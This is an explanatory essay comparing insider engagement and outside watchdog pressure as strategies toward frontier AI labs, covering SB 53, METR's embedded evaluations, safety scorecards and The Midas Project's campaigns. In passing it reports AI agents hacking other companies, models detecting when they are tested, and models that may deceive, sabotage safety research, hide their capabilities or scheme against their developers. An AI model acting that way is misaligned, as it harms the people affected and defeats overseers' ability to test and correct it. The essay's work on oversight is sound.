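# Constructive engagement and watchdog pressure as strategies toward AI companies

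## Two ways of influencing an AI company

Constructive engagement and watchdog pressure are two strategies for making frontier AI companies more careful. Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. People who choose constructive engagement work with a company as employees, evaluators, partners or advisers, and try to change its conduct through that role. People who choose watchdog pressure stay outside and try to make unsafe conduct damaging to the company by exposing lapses, running campaigns, filing complaints and suing. The two groups often share the same fears about the technology but disagree about what gets a company to change.

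Activists call cooperation the "inside game". Their "outside game" includes mass protest and campaigns for new laws as well as watchdog pressure.

### From employee to litigant

Few people use only constructive engagement or only watchdog pressure. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) describes a scale that runs from training models inside a lab to calling for every lab to shut down, and real people or groups hold most of the positions along it.

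Employees are closer to an AI company than anyone else who tries to influence it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about how to give AI systems safe motivations, joined Anthropic in late 2025 and can now put his arguments to the people who train its models. The job has a small visible drawback, in that Carlsmith (2025) opens *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* by stating that he speaks only for himself and not for his employer.

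An evaluator works for a separate organisation and tests a company's models under an agreement with that company. METR, a nonprofit, does this for several labs. It also investigates incidents, and in August 2026 it published its investigation of one in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked other companies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay marking a year since the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall that the public learned only that month how much worse the incident was than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. So an evaluator can cooperate with a company and still publish findings that embarrass it.

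The next group is independent researchers whom a company gives access to unreleased models, internal documents or staff that the public cannot reach. One example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose staff have worked with Anthropic on experiments with its Claude models. Redwood chooses its own questions, but it could not do some of the experiments without Anthropic's help.

Past this point, people mostly work from public evidence. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, publishes a scorecard that grades several companies against the same list of safety practices. In the winter 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall and every one got a D or an F on "existential safety", according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Lab Safety Culture*. A commitment tracker, such as the one kept by the watchdog group The Midas Project, compares what a company promised with what it has done. Graders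 and trackers don't need a company's permission, but they depend heavily on what it chooses to publish.

Campaigners want the company to notice them. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, after a short protest with the advocacy group PauseAI had left him frustrated. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that you press a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". In a more conventional corporate campaign, organisers put public pressure on one named company to grant one specific demand.

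Litigants are at the far end. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their teenage son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Litigants don't need the company's goodwill, and a court can order the company to hand over documents it would not show a partner.

### Why someone has to persuade or press

Much of what frontier companies do for safety is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent outside auditor check them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already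 taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised them before. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major developers.

Nobody can sue a company over a moral obligation, so wherever the law leaves a gap, people who want to influence the company face a choice between constructive engagement and watchdog pressure. For example, someone who thinks a company's auditor is too lax can try to persuade the company to hire a better one, or can embarrass it until it does.

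The most detailed voluntary promises are in safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for testing their models for severe risks and responding to each level of risk. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The plans use "if-then" rules. The company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or running a cyberattack without human help, sets a threshold for each, and tests its new models for them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have certain protections ready before it goes further, such as tighter security around the model's files or filters that block dangerous requests.

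Governments first turned this practice into a shared international pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the pledge, which Britain and South Korea brokered. Sixteen companies initially signed, including firms from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, and the UK government called this a world first. More had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris.

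According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set out the thresholds at which the company would deem a risk "intolerable" and the steps it would take to stay below them. The company would not develop or deploy a model if its protections could not keep the risk below those thresholds. It would also put resources into internal accountability and be open about how it was carrying out these commitments.

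The promise in the Seoul text is strong on paper because it includes not building something. But each company decides which risks count as intolerable, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments. Outsiders can check whether a signatory published a framework on time and followed it, but the Seoul text doesn't help them argue that the thresholds are far too high.

### What California made binding

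California has since given these plans some legal backing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency.

Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers," which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature requires these companies to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The statute defines a catastrophic risk roughly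 as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The requirement to implement the framework matters most, because a company that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case, so a watchdog group that spots a breach can complain to the Attorney General's office but cannot sue under the act. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill also lists a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stronger protection for employees who report safety violations.

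There are two large gaps. First, a company may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Second, the company still writes the framework, so it can change a threshold it finds inconvenient as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

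SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own plan but leaves the company mostly free to decide how good that plan is. People inside or outside the company still have to argue for a better plan, and someone has to check whether the company follows the one it has. Commitment trackers mainly check these plans and the Seoul pledge.

### How the split came about

AI safety began as a mostly cooperative effort. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people who wanted to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit joined organisations such as DeepMind in the early 2010s. Later generations took safety research jobs at the labs or went to work in think tanks and government.

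One reason was that hardly anyone in politics took the danger seriously, so there was no public to mobilise. Another was that many of the people involved were technical researchers who liked technical problems. *robo's Shortform* (robo, 2024), a widely endorsed post on the forum LessWrong, gives a less charitable account. In this account, the field spent a decade trying to stop people building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban.

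Transformer credits the quiet approach with securing significant computing power inside the labs for alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act. But Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed what seemed possible. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in August 2023, 82% of American adults said that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves. That year, advocates of a pause in AI development argued that the AI safety field was using only half of its available tactics. They said that AI companies had little reason beyond kindness to do what friendly safety researchers asked, and that public concern would give them another reason.

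The movement that followed was small at first. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, targeting the labs rather than governments. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became an instant bestseller. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that a member of Congress held it up in the chamber in January 2026.

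Many in the older, quieter part of the field were uneasy about a popular movement. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that such a movement would fall into crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and that reasonable organisations would suffer by association with protesters who look like crackpots. This worry grew late that year, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after someone linked to the group Stop AI purportedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

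### Two neighbouring disputes

Whether AI companies should stop or slow development is a separate question from whether engagement or pressure is the better way to get them to do it. People tend to treat favouring a pause and distrusting engagement as the same position because pause advocates did so much to build outside pressure on these companies.

Choosing engagement or watchdog pressure doesn't commit a person to a particular view on slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been among the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers the warnings from company leaders sincere because they gave the same ones before they had companies. Some employees go further than their bosses. A researcher with almost five years at OpenAI argues in a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that pacing the frontier more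 carefully won't by itself limit the long-term risk enough, because models are getting so good at noticing when people are watching them that tests reveal less and less. Plenty of watchdog work also has nothing to do with a pause, such as pressing a company to publish a safety report that it promised but never released.

The other confusion is with work inside government. Transformer counts government jobs and think-tank lobbying as part of the inside game, along with jobs at labs. This grouping describes temperament well, since all of these people work quietly and through institutions, but it describes their relation to a company less well. A civil servant who drafts rules for OpenAI is an insider in the state but an outside force to OpenAI. ControlAI, a British campaign group, lobbies politely. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 of them had backed its campaign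 on binding regulation, extinction risks and superintelligence, according to *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026). These distinctions don't settle whether a person who wants safer AI should take a job at Anthropic, sign an agreement to test its models, or publish a list of its broken promises.

On that narrower question, the two sides disagree about leverage, access, credibility and co-optation. Leverage is the ability to change what a company does through persuasion, reputation, law or money, and the two sides disagree about whether a company concedes more to people it trusts or to people who can hurt it. On access, they disagree about whether what a cooperating researcher gets to see is worth the conditions that come with it. On credibility, they disagree about whether lawmakers and the public put more faith in someone who has worked with the models or in someone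 who owes the company nothing. Co-optation is the process by which a critic who depends on a company comes to soften, delay or drop criticism of it.

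## The case for constructive engagement

The first argument for constructive engagement is about timing. A frontier AI company decides how to train and test a model, and whether its own staff may use it, long before the public knows the model exists. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay with Bharat Chandar, Frazier (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers have models months ahead of anything the public can use. Critics who wait for the release are therefore objecting to decisions the company made months earlier.

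Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies this to outside testers. Until recently, companies often let them test only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for some time, and a badly behaved model could already have tampered with its successor. Testing the finished model also reveals little about the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the hacks by OpenAI's agents, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits if people accept this argument, since it is trying to become a long-term evaluator inside companies, but the point about timing holds whoever does the testing.

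That early view requires the company's trust, which people who favour engagement think public attacks erode. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind made this case in September 2025, in an online debate about whether lab staff who want a halt to AI development should say so publicly. The researcher thought a ban politically hopeless and expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to make colleagues resent the trouble it caused the lab. In the second case, the researcher would lose influence over things that could actually change. The researcher advised staff who wanted to shift opinion inside a lab to write an internal memo, circulate it widely, and post the most alarming real examples of AI behaviour in popular internal channels.

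The researcher admitted that this discretion has a drawback. Lab staff generally need permission to talk to journalists, and communications departments often want the right to edit a podcast before it goes out. The researcher thought audiences should assume that such speakers are holding something back, but accepted that some would draw the wrong conclusions. An opponent in the debate thought this did real damage, because lawmakers judge how serious the danger is partly by what lab staff say about it.

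The social penalty for speaking critically also seems to vary by company. In the same debate, an Anthropic employee called the world's approach to AI development "incredibly reckless" and reported regularly saying such things at work with little penalty.

### Asking for something small

Advocates of engagement also argue that a specific, manageable request succeeds where a sweeping demand fails. One detailed account of how to make such requests comes from a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, who advises governments and describes three roles an advocate can take with an official. A "bazooka" delivers a prepared briefing, whatever the official needs that day. A "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on this month and helps with it, perhaps by sending a short note or making an introduction. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question close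 to the assistant's real concern. The assistant has then become an "advisor", and the official will listen to a franker account of the risks.

CeSIA worked this way on the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme in which AI developers report on their safety practices. It helped add questions about whistleblower protection and the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. These gains are modest, but a company that fills in the form now has to answer those questions.

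CeSIA's experience is with governments, so it supports engagement with companies only by analogy. The analogy holds fairly well for the number of decision-makers. The co-founder thinks advocates can risk aggressive tactics in a parliament with hundreds of members, but that such tactics are dangerous in a ministry where three or four people matter and all know each other. The top of an AI lab looks more like the ministry. The analogy is weaker on motive, because officials rarely give up revenue when they accept a suggestion. The co-founder also concedes that outside pressure may have created the access that insiders used. A colleague in French AI policy added that nobody can criticise work they never see, so bad advice can go uncorrected for a long time.

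Anthropic's founders made a larger version of the argument when they started the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a careful company can lead its competitors to be more careful too. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, so it warrants some skepticism. He does admit the main drawback: the method works best for the leading company, and being in the lead speeds up everyone else.

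### What evaluators learned with access

The best evidence that access is valuable is what evaluators have found with it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangements. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and looked at internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

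METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic explained that the cuts protected information that could speed up other AI developers. Protecting that information is reasonable, particularly to people who want the AI race to slow down, but it means readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

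In September, Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Amodei had pledged to let embedded evaluators publish their key findings without editorial control from Anthropic. METR did publish its key findings, so the company arguably kept its word. But a pledge that covers the findings and not the evidence behind them is worth much less than it sounded in September.

Even so, METR learned something no outsider could have. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was more hesitant in a private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would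 have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A commitment tracker with only the public report would have had little basis for the second conclusion.

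It is harder to show that the company then did anything differently. Later in November, Anthropic delayed training its next model, but the order of events doesn't show that METR's work caused the delay.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise that covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before they answer. Some redactions remained, but METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Apollo cites the report for the lesson that many risks depend as much on a company's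 controls and procedures, most of which outsiders cannot see, as on the model.

The only changes anyone can trace to METR's reviews are to documents. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic shared drafts, METR asked for more non-public evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. Better documents are useful because a company finds it harder to ignore a risk it has described accurately, but describing a risk well does not necessarily lead to safer conduct.

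METR's experience with Anthropic weakens the common fear that an evaluator who criticises a company will lose its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. Three months later, METR's staff were working inside Anthropic. A single case is weak evidence about how companies treat critics in general, but an honest working relationship would look like this.

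### How dependence softens criticism

The main objection to constructive engagement is that it can co-opt critics, even without bribes or threats. A critic can come to depend on a company through money, career hopes, a confidentiality agreement, or the company's control over what an evaluator tests and reports.

Douglas argues that these pressures add up across a field. Ideally, he says, people who want safer AI would combine friendly persuasion with outside pressure, but nobody coordinates the balance between the two. Each person responds to their own incentives, most of which favour getting closer to the labs. A junior researcher who holds back a criticism may be making a sensible choice, but if hundreds do the same, companies hear much less criticism than the researchers' private views would justify.

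As evidence on money, he points to Coefficient Giving, which he calls by far the largest funder of AI safety. He says that nearly all its spending on AI governance goes to the inside game, that it has never directly funded advocacy for a pause, and that one of its largest past grants bought a seat on OpenAI's board. He expects funding to tilt further toward the inside game as Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation give more. If he is right, a group can refuse all money from a lab and still depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with that lab's value.

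Douglas reports that safety fellowships place very high value on mentors who work at frontier labs, and that some people apply mainly because they see the fellowships as a quick route to a lab job. He has heard others worry about antagonising Anthropic. He describes Constellation, a shared research centre where lab staff have offices, as committed to influencing labs from within. He understands that Constellation withdrew access from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours halting AI development, because it saw the institute as too much of an outsider.

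These claims about particular organisations are Douglas's own, and he presents several of them as impressions or hearsay. Even if they are all accurate, they show only where money and people go, and a funder might back the inside game because it believes it works. To show that the field leans too far, Douglas also needs evidence that the next dollar or researcher would achieve more outside. If the facts hold up, his account does establish that the size of the inside camp is little evidence of the strength of its arguments, because people would drift that way regardless.

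Confidentiality terms affect employees most. A lab researcher who makes an important discovery about safety may have signed an agreement not to share it outside the lab. Evaluators face a milder form of the same problem, as METR's redacted report shows.

Company control over tests and reports is subtler. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact or veto their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more gently even if the company never uses it, and the public never learns of a review that the company blocked.

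Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values outside evaluators but doubts that they have much to verify yet, because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could prove false. Nor does anyone yet have a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore mostly offer expert judgement, and Cotra argues that nobody can build safety standards on judgement that others can't inspect.

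This makes safety-washing easier, which means using safety work or language to look responsible without changing conduct. A company can truthfully announce that independent experts have examined its models, and few readers will ask what the experts saw or who chose what to show them.

### Whether to take a job at a lab

The sharpest dispute is over whether to work for an AI company, since employees depend on a company more than anyone else does. Software engineers often ask one critic whether they should, and the critic always says no. The critic thinks a lab's main product is research that brings dangerous AI closer, and that most of its safety work either advances that research or serves as an excuse for it. For example, training models on human ratings began as a safety technique and turned out to be what made chatbots marketable. The critic credits labs with some landmark safety research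 but thinks they put far more effort into making models powerful.

The critic doubts the usual plans for doing good from inside an AI company. Someone who hopes to steer the company has to reach a senior position without absorbing its outlook, then push against its commercial interests and survive the backlash. Someone who hopes to blow the whistle needs seniority to see anything worth reporting, and can probably do it only once. They may also wait for an unmistakable sign of danger that never arrives, because the evidence builds up gradually.

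Frazier and Chandar, who work at universities, object on other grounds. They argue that when scholars leave for the labs, society loses people who know enough about AI to govern it, even if every one of those scholars keeps an independent mind.

Defenders of lab jobs reply that the jobs and the companies differ a great deal. The DeepMind researcher thought that the value of such a job depends heavily on the person, the role and the lab. The critic's case is much stronger against a job making the next model faster than against one designing monitoring for dangerous behaviour. Employees can also dissent. In the September 2025 debate, an OpenAI employee who opposed a pause still defended a colleague's right to call for one in public.

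Employees can also resign. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and former colleagues echoed the warning. Within days, Amodei pledged to embed evaluators, which Ough describes as a response to the alarm that followed. The case gives some support to both engagement and outside pressure. Coxon's warning carried weight because he had worked at Anthropic, but he had to give up his job to deliver it.

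The critic suggests working instead at organizations including METR, Apollo and Redwood Research, all of which cooperate with labs. So this is an argument against being a lab employee, and it doesn't undermine most of the case for constructive engagement.

### Which safeguards reach which pressures

Defenders of engagement accept that dependence is a danger and propose to limit it. Publication rights are the most direct protection against company control of reporting, and they can work even when some information stays secret. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR left out some details of the assurances it had received and some long extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato, answering a reader's question on METR's behalf, listed the omissions and confirmed that none of them had affected the conclusions, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. The Anthropic assessment shows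 the limit of this protection, because METR could say that important evidence was missing but could not let anyone else check it.

Refusing company money addresses only direct funding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve, since an evaluator who needs access depends on whoever grants it. These rules also don't cover donors who own shares in AI labs, or friendships between evaluators and lab employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works out of Constellation. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

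The hope of getting a lab job is the hardest pressure to address. California's protection for employees who report safety violations doesn't help a student who stays quiet in order to be hired. Funders could help by paying for careers spent entirely outside the labs, which no contract between an evaluator and a company can provide.

Broader access reduces a company's control over what evaluators test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished product. Some critics would add a rule that evaluators decline any job whose scope the company sets, unless they can tell the public about the limits. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can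 revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. Only a law could give evaluators authority that a company can't revoke, and in November Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles he wants in AI legislation.

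## The case for watchdog pressure

People who favour watchdog pressure argue that AI companies are racing each other, so even one that worries about safety has reason to cut corners. The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded in 2024, called this a market failure in its launch post. Most consumers think AI is risky and want the industry to slow down, but they have no easy way to show it when they choose a product. Johnston thought regulation was the best remedy but was coming too slowly. In the meantime, he argued, advocates could make careless companies more likely to lose customers and staff, worry investors, and face action from regulators and courts.

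Public promises make this easier. In *AI companies commitments*, an AI Lab Watch post, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman advises labs to both adopt good safety practices and announce them, partly because announcing a practice makes a lab more likely to follow through. An announcement also gives critics a standard that the company chose for itself. Activists can more easily show that a promised report is three months late than win a technical argument about whether a company's security is adequate.

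### How a corporate campaign works

Johnston learned his method at The Humane League, an animal welfare group whose campaigns helped get nearly every large American food company to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. Organisers pick one company and ask it, usually in private at first, for one thing it could plausibly grant. If the company ignores them, they go public with petitions and social media posts, then contact the people whose opinion the company cares about, and keep raising the pressure until it gives in. They then announce the win and take the same demand to a competitor, which will now look worse if it refuses.

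Campaigners don't have to change anyone's values for this to work. Most people already disliked battery cages, and campaigners only had to connect that dislike to the eggs at a particular restaurant. Johnston thought campaigners could use the public's unease about AI in the same way.

Readers of the launch post weren't sure that the tactics of animal campaigns would work on AI companies. One pointed out that Cognition, the first target, sold a coding tool mainly to other businesses, while animal campaigns seemed to work only on companies that sell to the public. Johnston answered that catering firms had been among the animal movement's best targets, because a single university or hospital can threaten to move a contract worth millions. He also cited hundreds of pledges from food manufacturers, and the reader conceded the point. But the reader had also suggested that AI companies care less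 about their public image than about new regulation and losing employees to competitors. If so, a campaign should achieve more by targeting staff and lawmakers than by targeting customers.

### The Midas Project's record

Cognition makes Devin, an agent that can browse the web, write code and run it without help. By mid-2024 investors valued the company at $2 billion, but Johnston could not find any safety policy it had published, and it had not answered his emails. The group demanded that Cognition release a safety policy like those of the leading labs, under which it would test its product for dangerous capabilities.

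Cognition released an acceptable use policy. Such a policy restricts how customers may use a product but doesn't commit the company to testing anything, so the response fell well short of the demand. In a funding appeal later that year, The Midas Project admitted that it wasn't strong enough.

One reader of the launch post had also questioned the choice of Cognition as a target, since it builds mostly on other companies' models and the worst risks probably come from the companies that train them. Johnston largely agreed, but said that bigger companies take more resources to beat. Animal groups had started by getting local restaurants to drop foie gras and worked up to McDonald's. His group had spent less than $25,000 and had one full-time employee, so he thought it made sense to start small, though he accepted that AI left less time to work up to bigger targets.

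The group's next projects relied more on documentation. Its Seoul Tracker compared companies' conduct with the commitments they had made at the Seoul summit, especially the promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In May 2025 the group reported that xAI, which had published only a draft, had missed its own deadline for a finished version. xAI published the finished version that August. The tracker may have sped this up, but xAI had already promised a framework and might have finished it anyway.

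OpenAI was a much larger target. In 2025 the group published The OpenAI Files, a collection of evidence about the company's leadership, culture and plan to loosen the nonprofit's control over the business. More than 10,000 people signed an open letter that year asking OpenAI to explain how the restructuring would affect its legal duties to the public. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. By then it had also faced a lawsuit from Elon Musk and months of scrutiny from two state attorneys general, so the letter probably played only a small part in the revisions.

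The group also filed a tax complaint about OpenAI in 2025. Complaints like this are a cheap way for a small organisation to try to get a regulator to use its powers. But American tax authorities keep their inquiries confidential, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a complaint started an investigation or went unread.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that since January had made it illegal for large developers to violate their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in the company's framework, which means it might help someone do serious damage by hacking. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports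 that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, designed to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It argued, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that ability.

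Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. This seems right, because SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could easily and lawfully have adopted the narrower rule. If a company can instead decide what its rule means in the report that accompanies the model, the rule doesn't constrain it much.

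The group had less evidence about autonomy. It noted that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks without help, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but the group did not have the company's test results or its experts' reasoning. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have said much more about this half of the dispute.

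The office of California's Attorney General told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Penalties could reach millions of dollars, which OpenAI could easily afford, so the embarrassment and the precedent matter more than the money. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI had opposed SB 53 while it was before the legislature, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025).

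### Grading companies that promise little

Commitment trackers can make the least responsible companies look fine, because a company that promises little has few promises to break. Scorecards avoid this by judging every company against the same criteria.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, launched one of the first as an unfunded, one-person project. He listed things that labs could do to reduce extreme risks, then checked public information to see who was doing them. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. The new version had seven categories, each with a weight that reflected how much it mattered for safety at the time and how well the criteria captured it. These were the results for four of the seven companies in July 2025:

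| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming (models secretly working against their developers) | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
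| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** |

The overall score is the sum of each category score multiplied by its weight. Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment, weighted at 27%, contributes about 12 points, and its safety research adds between 9 and 10. The other five categories add only about 6 together. The leading company therefore earned most of its score for studying the dangers, and very little for preparing to stop a scheming model or to keep a hostile state from stealing its models.

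AI Lab Watch's scores look more precise than they are. The site describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he didn't feel great about them and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then displayed so many numbers. Another reader asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and that nobody had a better substitute.

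The ranking doesn't depend on his weights. If all seven categories count equally, Anthropic gets about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. But the individual scores are still one person's opinion.

The Future of Life Institute's index relies on a panel of experts and gives letter grades. The C+ that topped its winter 2025 edition sounds mediocre, while 27% sounds like a failing mark. On either scorecard, the gaps between companies matter more than the marks. The institute also looks at lobbying. Its *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records, for example, that Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. Stein-Perlman tracked lobbying too, but kept it separate from his scores. Including it seems better to me in principle, since a company can run excellent tests while fighting any law that would require them.

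Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025 and now describes his work as research on priorities for philanthropy. The scores therefore predate SB 53 and the hacks by OpenAI's agents, and are out of date as a description of the industry.

### What critics say against pressure

Johnston himself raises some of the best objections. In the 2024 appeal, The Midas Project conceded that it had no strong record of changing how AI companies assess risk. Johnston attributed this to threshold effects, in which companies ignore a threat to their reputation until the group behind it is large enough. That is plausible, but any struggling campaign could offer the same explanation. He did add that without signs of clear impact, the group would at some point consider closing or trying something else.

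Some critics doubt that a bigger campaign would do much better. They expect companies to drop voluntary safety plans when the plans become inconvenient, and they don't think public anger can outweigh the business reasons for doing so, so they think advocates should focus on legislation. SB 53 weakens this objection a little, since a watchdog can now point to a legal duty as well as a broken promise. But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how much a company can still contest.

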